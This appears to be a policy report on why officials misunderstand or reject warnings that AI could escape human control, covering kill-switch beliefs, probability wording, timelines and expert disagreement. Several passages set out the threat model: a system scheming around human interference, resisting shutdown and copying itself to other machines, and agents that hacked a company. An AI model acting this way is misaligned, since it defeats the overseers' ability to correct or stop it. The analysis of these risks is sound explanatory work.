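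Other officials don't ask what the danger is, because the technology hasn't impressed them. A member of a parliamentarian's staff told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She says this view is relatively common. But the warning is that future systems could escape human control, and the weaknesses of a current chatbot don't rule that out. Parliamentarians who had asked ChatGPT for a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but she doesn't think that gave them a sense of what AGI would mean.

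She jokes that people learn more from watching a robot do a backflip than from any polished pitch. The backflip is evidence of ability, but it may also mislead them, because it encourages people to picture the danger as a metal body when most of the systems that worry briefers are software. Many people already associate AI with robots. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) cites a UK survey in which 155 of the 622 people who described AI treated it as another word for robots.

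The chatbot objection has probably weakened since García Martínez heard it. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* reports the hacking of a private company, one of several incidents in summer 2026. An official who has read about these incidents is less likely to think AI is only good for recipes, but could easily conclude that the agents must have been malicious, which leads to a different mistake.

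García Martínez finds that some people think a system has to be conscious or evil to "scheme". She answers that a system can work out that its developer's intended strategy isn't the best way to reach its own long-term goals. A car's navigation system can find a way around a closed road without resenting whoever closed it. In the argument for loss of control, human interference is the same kind of obstacle, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings.

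Altman's line about tools and creatures was unhelpful, even if it was a reasonable description of GPT-4, because it leaves the listener with two choices, and anyone who rejects the idea of a living machine will choose the tool. García Martínez instead tells parliamentarians that companies are developing both tools and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction.

Another parliamentarian accepted that a company might build something dangerous but was sure that "the board will stop it. That is what boards are for!" García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. Most people will admit that they don't, but this is a weak reply, because nothing works perfectly and we still rely on boards. A better reply is that this board would have to discover the danger in time to act, even though the company's own engineers can't fully explain how the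 system works. It would then have to accept the disadvantage of stopping while its competitors carried on.

The parliamentarian still had a point, because companies do have reasons to be careful that briefers often say little about. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, pointed out in September 2026 that AI companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman told staff that week he was willing to slow down OpenAI's most advanced work on his own. A briefer who argues that companies won't stop themselves has to address statements like Altman's.

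The simplest of these beliefs is that people will always be able to switch AI off, and the most powerful person to express it is President Trump. In September 2026 reporters asked him about a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. "We'll always have something to stop them," Trump said. "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Five months earlier, he had said only that there "should be" a kill switch for AI, without explaining how it would work, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026).

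He left out the last step of the argument, in which a capable system has both a reason to avoid shutdown and the means to do so. Coxon's explanation was that AI is just code and could copy itself to other computers, so unplugging one machine would leave the rest running. This assumes that a system could get copies running elsewhere before anyone noticed and stopped them. An official who doubts that assumption understands the argument better than one who has never heard it.

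Wanting an off-switch is sensible, but it is a mistake to assume the switch will work without asking who would use it, when they would know to do so, and whether the system could interfere. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill, would create a federal kill switch for emergencies and put independent government auditors inside AI companies. The auditors matter because somebody has to notice the emergency before anyone can use the switch.

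Some AI experts share this belief with politicians. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked AI experts whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems whose work is too complex to check directly, agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about the problem may change people's minds, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

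### One roundtable, many dangers

Officials usually encounter several of these questions at once. On 16 April 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a joint roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", where members raised at least six separate dangers.

*Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison, listed growth, productivity, industrial competitiveness and national defence as topics, but not loss of control. Burlison, who chaired one of the subcommittees, urged leaders to embrace AI's contribution to the economy, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). He also said that one panelist's automated factories reminded him of *Star Trek*.

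The news agency AP reported the other members' concerns. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, raised the leaking of government data to chatbots, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, raised fake pornography. In both cases the system does what somebody asks, and the problem is the person asking. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the government's use of AI in the war with Iran, and AI's energy use and effect on the climate. The climate concern applies even if AI works perfectly and everyone uses it well.

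Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on people's districts. He seems to have meant an uprising by voters, not by machines. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, imagined looking back in ten years to find that "the house is on fire", but AP doesn't quote him on the cause.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system would block lethal action on moral grounds. His fear was closer to the briefers' concern than it first appears, because both involve a machine that disobeys. But a refusal can come from rules that a company deliberately trained into its model, and an official can deal with that by demanding a different model. McGuire may have been thinking of Anthropic's policy, since the company had recently been in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI. The briefers are worried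 about goals that nobody chose and that customers can't remove by negotiating with the company.

Many members were also nervous about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it seemed able to break into banks and government agencies. That is a serious danger, but a model that hacks a bank on a criminal's instructions is still under someone's control.

Only one of the questions AP quotes was about human destruction. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Crane raised the same concern as the briefers, although he didn't say how the destruction would happen.

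AP reports that Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he wanted the federal government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. This is a good example of informed disagreement, because Atkinson accepted that people don't understand these systems well but rejected the conclusion that they will probably kill us. He had come to talk about something else. ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) lists his main points, including an estimate that the US economy would be 22% larger by 2045 if productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than the baseline.

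AP quotes nobody who explained the warning, so it would be unfair to count the roundtable as a failure to understand it. The members' concerns were also mostly reasonable. But a member who has already sat through a discussion of AI's dangers, including one question about destruction, may feel that they have dealt with AI risk. A briefer's later request for a meeting about superintelligence will then sound like more of the same.

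### What people mean by AI

Part of the trouble is that "artificial intelligence" has no agreed meaning. In 2019, Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and examined 40 policy documents from governments, non-profits and companies. They divided definitions into two broad groups. Some compare AI with people, for example by describing it as a machine that imitates human thought. Others describe what a system does, such as how well it achieves its goals.

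Researchers preferred functional definitions of AI. In one survey, 72% of the definitions they wrote were about function, and in another, 65% chose a functional definition from a list of examples. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thinking or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Only 18 researchers wrote a definition, and the two people classifying the definitions initially agreed on just 56%. The policy documents included texts by Microsoft and OpenAI, so they don't directly show what officials think, and all of them are older than ChatGPT. But a simpler check gave a similar result. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the documents' definitions and 28% of the researchers'.

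Krafft and colleagues worried that human-like definitions would make officials think too much about hypothetical future machines and neglect the systems already in use. Four in five of the researchers counted automatic licence plate readers as AI, for example, while an earlier study had found that city employees didn't. Campaigners against extinction risk have nearly the opposite complaint, that officials think only about today's systems. But human-like definitions are a problem for them too, because if AI means an imitation person, it is natural to ask whether it is conscious and whether it hates us. A functional definition leads more directly to asking what the system will do to reach its goal, which is the question that matters for loss of control.

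Functional definitions can also hide the problem. Krafft and colleagues recommended, as a model for policymakers, the definition then used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It described AI as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". Under that wording, the goals always come from people, so a system pursuing a goal that nobody gave it wouldn't fit the definition. An official who took it literally would find it hard to say what the briefers are afraid of.

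The words for more advanced AI are no clearer. Within a few minutes in May 2023, Blumenthal quoted a line about "superhuman machine intelligence", Altman replied about GPT-4, and Marcus predicted that AGI, perhaps 50 years away, would replace a large share of human jobs. Nobody explained how the three were related. García Martínez advises briefers to replace terms like "AGI" and "frontier systems" with plain explanations, and to begin with more basic background than seems necessary. This helps, but it takes up much of a 45-minute meeting.

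### Misunderstanding, disagreement and choice

An official who responds to a warning about superintelligence by talking about jobs may have misunderstood it, found it unconvincing, or believed it but decided that voters would rather hear about jobs. That decision would make sense before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Many voters oppose new data centres near their homes and worry about jobs and their children's education, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026).

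To tell these explanations apart, a briefer could ask officials why the people giving the warning think an AI system might resist being switched off, and then whether those people are right. An official who answers the first question accurately and says no to the second disagrees with the warning. One who says that the machine would have to be angry has misunderstood it, even if they sign the statement. Asking officials only whether they believe the warning wouldn't reveal this difference. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Measuring what people know about climate science* makes the same point about climate change, where asking people if they "believe in" human-caused warming doesn't measure what they know about the evidence.

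Briefers can also learn from how an official responds when they answer an objection. García Martínez tells briefers not to accept "That won't happen" as an answer, and to ask what belief is behind it. If the official says that somebody would pull the plug, the briefer can explain the worry about copies. An official who had misunderstood should then agree or raise a better objection. If the official instead moves straight on to an unrelated reason, the off-switch probably wasn't why they rejected the warning.

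Trump's remarks show why a single quotation isn't enough to establish that an official misunderstood the warning. His "little gear" remark suggests that he hadn't taken in the claim that a system might resist. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that it wasn't clear the president understood the technology, but the source was anonymous and the industry was lobbying on the issue. That same week Trump said his only concern was failing to win in AI, and a few days later he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and compared them to warnings about climate change. He may have misunderstood the argument, but competition with China and distrust of the people giving the warning could have led him to reject it even if he had understood it.

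Other officials who rejected the same calls for a slowdown are easier to classify, because their positions don't depend on a mistake about how AI works. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the US, and he wanted companies to take the lead on safety. Sacks told company heads that he couldn't see what they saw in their labs, that he would support them if they decided to slow down, and that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. He didn't answer the companies' argument that one company slowing down achieves little if its competitors carry on, but overlooking that argument is different from thinking that AI can't escape control.

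Showing that an official chose a subject for its appeal to voters would require knowing what the official says in private. Such evidence may exist for Blumenthal, who thanked Altman and Montgomery at the hearing for also meeting senators privately. Notes from those meetings, or the briefing papers his staff prepared, could show whether anyone had explained to him what Altman's sentence meant. If someone had, he chose to ask about jobs instead. Votes and bills are easier to find but harder to interpret, because an official may support a retraining bill for many reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

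Few politicians would agree to an interview designed to find out what they have misunderstood, but their staff might. García Martínez finds that staff ask more questions and are more open about what they haven't followed. They are also often the ones who will have to explain the subject to the politician later.

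## How officials weigh odds, dates and the people who give them

Officials who understand the argument that humans could lose control of AI still have to decide whether to believe it. Few can check it themselves, and nobody can show them a superintelligence, so they have to judge it by the odds and dates other people give and by what they think of those people.

### Words for odds

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds those words meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the planning head because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, and their answers ranged from 20%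 to 80%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls wondering whether the board had spent five months agreeing only on wording.

The attack never came. That fits an estimate of 20% better than one of 80%, but one event can't show which board member was right, and the vague wording meant that nobody had to admit a mistake. A briefer who calls extinction "a real possibility" is protected in the same way, but may mean 2% or 50%, and the official will fill in their own number.

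Kent's remedy was a short list of terms with numerical odds attached. He wanted to reserve "possible", with no modifier, for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the numbers gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to make the list official. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, later adopted a similar scale.

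| Kent's term | Kent's odds | Nearest IPCC term | IPCC's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | Very likely | Over 90% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | Likely | Over 66% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | Very unlikely | Under 10% |

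Neither scale has a good word for the best-known estimate of extinction risk. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades at 10 to 20%. On the IPCC's scale, that is "unlikely". On Kent's, 10 to 12% is "almost certainly not", and anything between 12% and 20% has no term. "Unlikely" is accurate, but an official who hears it will probably move on to the next subject, because the word doesn't convey how bad the event would be.

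Readers misunderstand these terms even when they have the definitions in front of them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009), 223 volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best guess at the intended probability, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit. Some saw only the sentences, while others could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. For "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, 6% of readers with the table gave a range that stayed above that threshold, compared with 3% of those without it. That is a strict test, and about two-thirds of each group were partly right. But for "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range entirely outside the IPCC's.

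When readers misjudge these terms, they mostly place them too close to 50%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger experiment, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, which found this pattern in every sample. "Very likely" sounded less likely to readers than the IPCC meant, and "very unlikely" sounded more likely. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning and made their interpretations more alike across languages.

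Better definitions of probability words also help. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood lists of definitions based on ordinary usage better than those of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council or UK Defence Intelligence. By Budescu's figures, though, readers' estimates matched such a list only about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

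The readers in the IPCC experiments were members of the public, and officials who read risk assessments for a living may do better. Still, a briefer who wants an official to understand that a probability is 15% should give the number.

### What numbers do to a decision

Many intelligence agencies have avoided stating odds as numbers because they fear that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials at two US military colleges, most of them senior officers. The officials read invented scenarios, such as a plan to rescue hostages, and rated on a seven-point scale their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that the chance was 65%.

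Officials given numbers were less willing to act than those given words, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created false confidence. In a sample of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. One explanation is that "likely" lets readers assume the odds are comfortably high, whereas 65% makes it clear that there is about a one-in-three chance the hostages are somewhere else.

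The evidence from officials only weakly supports the abstract's broader claim that numbers make decision makers less willing to support risky actions. Among the other 208, who read several scenarios, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be due to chance. The clearest drop in that sample, 0.92 points, came in the same middling version of the hostage rescue that the 199 had read. The claim holds up better among the 1,458 members of the public who took the survey online.

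It is hard to say what this means for superintelligence. In the rescue scenario, the number was the chance that a plan rested on correct information, so a lower number was a reason to hold back. Hinton's number is the chance of the danger itself. Cautious officials may respond to 15% differently depending on what they see as the gamble. Those who think it is regulation may ask for more research before legislating, while those who think it is building superintelligence may want the companies to wait.

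Officials also put their own odds on what they hear, and they are usually overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected over 63,000 judgements from 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He asked, for example, how likely it was that NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

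Friedman scored each official by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one) and averaging the results. Lower scores are better, and someone with no idea who answers "50%" to everything gets 0.250. The average official got 0.280, and 68% would have scored better by answering "50%" every time. The statements officials rated as more likely were more often true, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

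About two minutes of reading made officials' judgments more accurate. Friedman told a randomly chosen group that earlier participants had been overconfident and showed them a graph of the results. Their scores averaged 0.274, where lower is better, compared with 0.291 for officials who hadn't seen the graph. The gain is useful, but the group still scored worse than if they had always said 50%.

These were quick answers to a survey, and an official would take more care over a real decision. But the pattern matters for briefers because the officials were especially prone to believe false statements. That could make them too quick to accept that AI will escape control or, equally, that the companies have the problem under control.

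### How officials change their minds

Economists often describe learning from evidence with a simple formula:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new result − old estimate)

Someone with a *k* of 0 ignores the new result, and someone with a *k* of 1 adopts it completely. A person who updates correctly chooses *k* by comparing how uncertain they were beforehand with how uncertain the new result is, regardless of whether they like the result.

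In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville measured *k* among 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid practitioners and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects that a programme such as school meals might have on enrolment. They then saw results from two hypothetical studies and estimated again. One of the results was, at random, two percentage points better or worse than the person had expected.

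People changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six typical studies, a respondent would think the programme about 9% more effective than an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would. The respondent would also be too confident, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than the unbiased person's. The evidence that people paid too little attention to the studies' margins of error was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of three tests.

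An experiment found policymakers no more biased than researchers, though it included so few policymakers that it could have missed a difference. Policymakers started with higher expectations of the programmes than researchers did, and were surer of those expectations, despite being less familiar with the research.

Optimism about a new school meals programme may not carry over to the risk of human extinction. If it did, a company's reassurance would influence an official more than equally strong evidence that its systems were dangerous. But people don't always favour good news. The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* summarises research in which people who strongly believed in man-made climate change, and favoured an international agreement, changed their beliefs far more after unexpected bad news than after unexpected good news. The researchers warn that mixed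 evidence could therefore divide a population further. A briefer who shows a committee a new report on AI incidents could make its worried members more worried without changing the sceptics' minds.

### Hinton's odds, year by year

Officials work to budgets and terms of office, so they may want to convert a thirty-year risk into a yearly one. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, *r*, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − *r* and the chance of surviving thirty is (1 − *r*)³⁰. Hinton's lower figure of 10% means a 0.9 chance of surviving thirty years, so *r* is about 0.35% a year. His upper figure of 20% means a 0.8 chance, so *r* is about 0.74%. Over a five-year parliament, the risk of extinction is between 1.7% and 3.7%.

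An official could find this reassuring, because a risk below 1% a year sounds like the kind that flood defences are built to handle, and most of it falls after the next election. The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a false assumption.

A town faces a similar risk of flooding each year because it gets new weather each year. The danger Hinton warns of depends on a technology that nobody has built. Until someone does, the risk from that source is close to zero, and afterwards it could be very high. In an invented example, a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within thirty years, multiplied by a 25% chance that it then kills everyone, gives 15%, the middle of Hinton's range. If the system arrives in the eighth year, the officials in power face a 25% risk, whereas spreading the 15% evenly over thirty years would give about half a percent for that year. If it hasn't arrived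 after twenty years, that shows the technology was slow to come, but not that it is safe.

The best argument for acting early is that the risk may not be spread evenly over time. If the risk is the same every year, putting off a law for a year adds less than one percentage point, whichever year it is. If the danger depends on one technology, most delays do no harm, but one of them could be catastrophic, and nobody knows in advance which one.

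It also gives sceptics a respectable reason to wait. Someone who agrees that superintelligence would carry a 25% risk of extinction, but expects the technology to be forty years away, can reasonably think that parliament has more urgent work this year. The official and the briefer may then spend the meeting arguing about how dangerous superintelligence is, when they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

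It is also unclear what Hinton assumes governments will do when he puts the odds at 10 to 20%. If he already allows for sensible regulation, the risk without it must be higher. If he assumes governments will do nothing, regulation could lower it. Unlike the weather, the risk depends on what officials do next, so they should ask which assumption the speaker is making.

### A year left to act

In September 2026 Hinton estimated that there was about a year left to act. An official who wanted a second opinion could have consulted the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's demanding definition of AGI requires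 AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Hinton's one year and the panel's twenty-four years measure different things. Hinton was estimating how long people have to respond, while the panel was estimating when the technology will arrive. The time to respond has to run out before the technology arrives, because laws and treaties take years and safety research may take longer. A median of 2050 also allows for a substantial chance of an earlier arrival.

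That only closes part of the gap. If AGI is 25 years away, it isn't obvious why the chance to act should end in 2027. Either something else would have to end it, such as companies becoming too powerful to regulate, or Hinton would have to expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. The panel's estimate could easily be too late. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and most of the national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed expected AGI-like systems by 2032. An official should treat 2050 as one serious estimate among several, and ask Hinton why the chance to act would end after a year.

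The answer matters because in September 2027 officials will probably see the same parliament, the same companies and no catastrophe, whether or not Hinton was right that the chance to act would be gone by then. An uneventful year therefore shouldn't change anybody's mind about a deadline of this kind. It will anyway, because most people remember "a year left" as a prediction that something terrible would happen within a year.

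The briefer who comes back that autumn will also be in an awkward position, because saying it is too late leaves nothing to ask for, and saying there is still time means the deadline was wrong, or at least loose. Friedman and colleagues describe the suspicion that intelligence analysts prefer vague estimates because they can reinterpret them afterwards, and an official could fairly suspect a campaigner of doing the same. The official's memory of that warning would then count against the next one, even if it came from someone else, since few officials keep track of which briefer said what.

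Refusing to give dates doesn't work well either, because officials are likely to deal first with work that has a deadline, such as a budget due on Thursday. It would be better to tie the deadline to something officials can see. A briefer could say that a law needs to pass before companies hand most of their research to AI systems, and explain how an outsider could tell that this was happening. If the briefer expects it within a year and it doesn't happen, the official learns that progress was slower than predicted, and the briefer can admit the mistake about timing without abandoning the argument about control.

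### Whether company heads are exaggerating

When the head of an AI company says that AI might end the world, some officials will suspect a commercial motive. The suspicion is reasonable, because saying that a product could wipe out humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which can attract investors. Warnings can also help a large company if they lead to rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

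But the accusation treats two claims by company heads as one. They say that their company will soon build superintelligence, and that people might not be able to control it. A company raising money has an obvious reason to exaggerate the first claim but much less reason to exaggerate the second, since few customers want a product that its maker can't switch off. So an official who distrusts company heads should discount their predicted dates more than their warnings about losing control.

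Altman's record doesn't neatly fit the accusation that he uses the fear of extinction as advertising. He published his line about the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, some months before he helped found OpenAI. When Senator Blumenthal read it back to him at a hearing in 2023, he talked about jobs. Someone using that fear to advertise would probably have taken the chance to repeat the warning. But his answer doesn't make him look especially candid either. It fits the simpler theory that company heads adjust the warning to the audience, so an official can't learn much from how worried one of them sounds on a given day.

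Briefers usually reply that people who don't need to persuade investors give the same warnings. Jacob Coxon warned the public after resigning from Anthropic, and people who leave a leading AI company normally give up a very large salary. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Bengio is an academic.

This is a good reason to think the critics are honest but a weaker reason to think they are right, because people can give up a salary for a mistaken belief. Former employees and academics also have interests, including attention, research funding and being proved right. They depend on the companies for much of what they know about the newest systems, so if the companies exaggerate how fast they are progressing, the critics may repeat the exaggeration in good faith.

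There is some evidence against the idea that AI companies teach their staff to talk about extinction as a sales pitch. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked AI experts whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People working in industry averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27, so the industry group was more inclined to call the risks overstated. But fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, and many of them may never have worked at a company that is trying to build AGI.

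### What a list of names proves

Since officials can't settle the question of motives, briefers such as García Martínez rely on the signatories of the 2023 statement. This is effective and honest, because a minister who can't check an argument about machine learning can at least check whether serious people believe it, and the list shows that they do.

The signed statement can't show how likely its signatories think extinction is. They agreed to a sentence, just as Kent's board agreed to "serious possibility", and someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. The list of signatories also leaves out everyone who refused to sign. The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is better evidence because it counted people who weren't worried, though researchers could still ignore the invitation.

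Many of the signatories know one another, have read the same papers and found the same argument convincing, so a hundred names are weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations would be. If that argument has a flaw, they may all have missed it. The signatory who most impresses officials also isn't always the most expert. The parliamentarian who was struck by Bill Gates's signature was responding to fame, since Gates doesn't do research on controlling AI.

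### When the experts disagree

Officials are used to advisers who give them different odds. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the deputy director of the CIA put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and by other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. Settling near the middle was sensible enough when the advisers were twenty points apart.

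Expert estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by almost 100 percentage points. The 2025 survey of AI experts mentions Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who puts it at effectively zero. An official who averages the two gets roughly 50%, a number that neither man believes and that nobody has given the official any reason to accept.

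The same survey suggests why they are so far apart. The experts tended to fall into two groups. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that the risks are overstated. Those in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may be impossible to control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. An official who invites one expert is therefore likely to hear a set of connected beliefs, and may not realise that another equally qualified expert would reject most of them.

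The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for one step in the argument for AI risk, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. (The survey's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the survey's table.) A briefer could tell an official, with some truth, that many sceptics are rejecting an argument they have never studied.

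But as with the survey's question about the off-switch, people who were already worried may have read more about the subject. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme that had also supported the survey's author. Only 10% of the people he emailed answered. The survey is useful for showing how the beliefs are related, but an official can't use it to determine which group is right.

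More facts about today's AI may not settle it either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about how things stand now. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

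Podcast guests are an odd sample, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them. The result is still useful to officials. The disagreement is mainly about forecasts rather than values, so an official doesn't have to decide whether the optimists care less about humanity. But an official can't look up which forecast is right. Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement, so a minister shouldn't expect one round table to do better.

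Disagreement among experts doesn't by itself justify inaction, though some officials will conclude that it does. Suppose an official thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that people like Hinton are right to put the risk at 15%, and that otherwise the risk is zero. The official's overall estimate is still 1.5%, which is high for the death of everyone. But the same calculation would justify acting on almost any prediction that is terrible enough, including ones that officials rightly ignore. Hinton's reputation is a reason to hear him out, but the official has to judge from the argument and the evidence whether his view deserves one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

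An official can learn more by asking both an optimist and a pessimist what new abilities they expect AI systems to have in two years, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. If an expert answers clearly, the official can check the answer without any training in AI. If both experts give the same answers, the next two years won't help to decide between them, and the official will have to act or wait without knowing who is right.

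## Why some officials conclude that nothing can be done

Some officials accept the warning about superintelligence but do nothing because they think no response would help. More evidence of the danger won't change this fatalism, because these officials already believe that people could lose control of AI. They need a reason to think that acting would make a difference.

García Martínez has met this reaction in the UK, where some people point out that nobody has managed to get videos of suicides off the internet and ask, "how are we supposed to manage something as powerful as this?" She doesn't name a speaker, so the line may be her summary of several conversations. But others had seen social media, a tool for connecting people, become linked with isolation and addiction, and this helped them see why government should plan for a technology before the harm appears.

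"I don't have faith in this institution," Representative Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said at the House roundtable in April 2026, meaning that he didn't expect Congress to set common-sense guardrails. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had expressed much the same doubt in July 2023.

Frost may not be a fatalist, though. AP reports that he was hopeful about AI curing diseases and helping the economy, and that he feared disaster if lawmakers didn't deal with the technology early, which suggests he thought they could still act. An official who had given up would have little reason to say so to colleagues with the press listening, and Frost may have been trying to shame them into doing something. Fatalism takes several forms in these remarks, but a handful of remarks from two legislatures can't show how common it is.

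### Four claims that sound alike

Officials who call the problem hopeless may mean that nobody can stop the technology, that rivals won't stop developing it, that their own institution can't act, or that they personally have no power. An answer to one of these claims may not address the others.

Eli Crane told the April roundtable that AI "is not going anywhere". That is probably true of the AI people already use, and García Martínez accepts it in her reply to defeatists. She says nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can stop superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet. A briefer could add that a regulator would have fewer people to watch, since only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, while anyone with a phone can upload a video. Senator Bernie Sanders said in April that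 four of these companies would spend nearly $700 billion on data centres this year, and building work on that scale is hard to hide. The answer would be weaker if training became cheap, or if somebody copied a finished model and posted it online, where it could spread as the videos do.

But the person who mentioned the videos may have meant that government has already failed at the easier job of removing them. Telling that person to act now only adds urgency, and a close deadline doesn't make a government more competent. García Martínez's comparison with medicines and aircraft is a better answer because it shows that governments can make powerful companies prove a product is safe before selling it.

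Frost's doubt was about Congress. At the same roundtable, Spencer Overton, a law professor, told members that constituents were looking to them, not companies, for protection. That is a reason Congress should act, which Frost already believed. Evidence about his colleagues would address his doubt better. In the UK, ControlAI was told at the outset that lawmakers would never support a statement worded so strongly, but 125 had signed it by May 2026. Such predictions can be too pessimistic, and they give members who believe them a reason not to try. However, signatures are much easier to get than a majority for a bill, so the list only partly answers Frost's doubt.

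An official may instead think that their own country could stop, but that China or a foreign company would carry on. Sanders ended his April panel by recalling that countries had worked together on nuclear weapons and pandemics, and said, "We can do it on this." Nuclear treaties are a useful precedent because enemies agreed to limits, though only after both sides had built the weapons. Pandemics are a weaker precedent because many officials remember countries competing for masks and vaccines. According to Broadband Breakfast, Xue Lan, the Chinese adviser on the same panel, called the idea of a US–China race an "inaccurate narrative" and said the two countries share an interest in safety research. But he can't speak for what Beijing would sign, and an official would also need to know how each side could check on the other. Some measures don't depend on rivals, such as requiring companies at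 home to report dangerous incidents.

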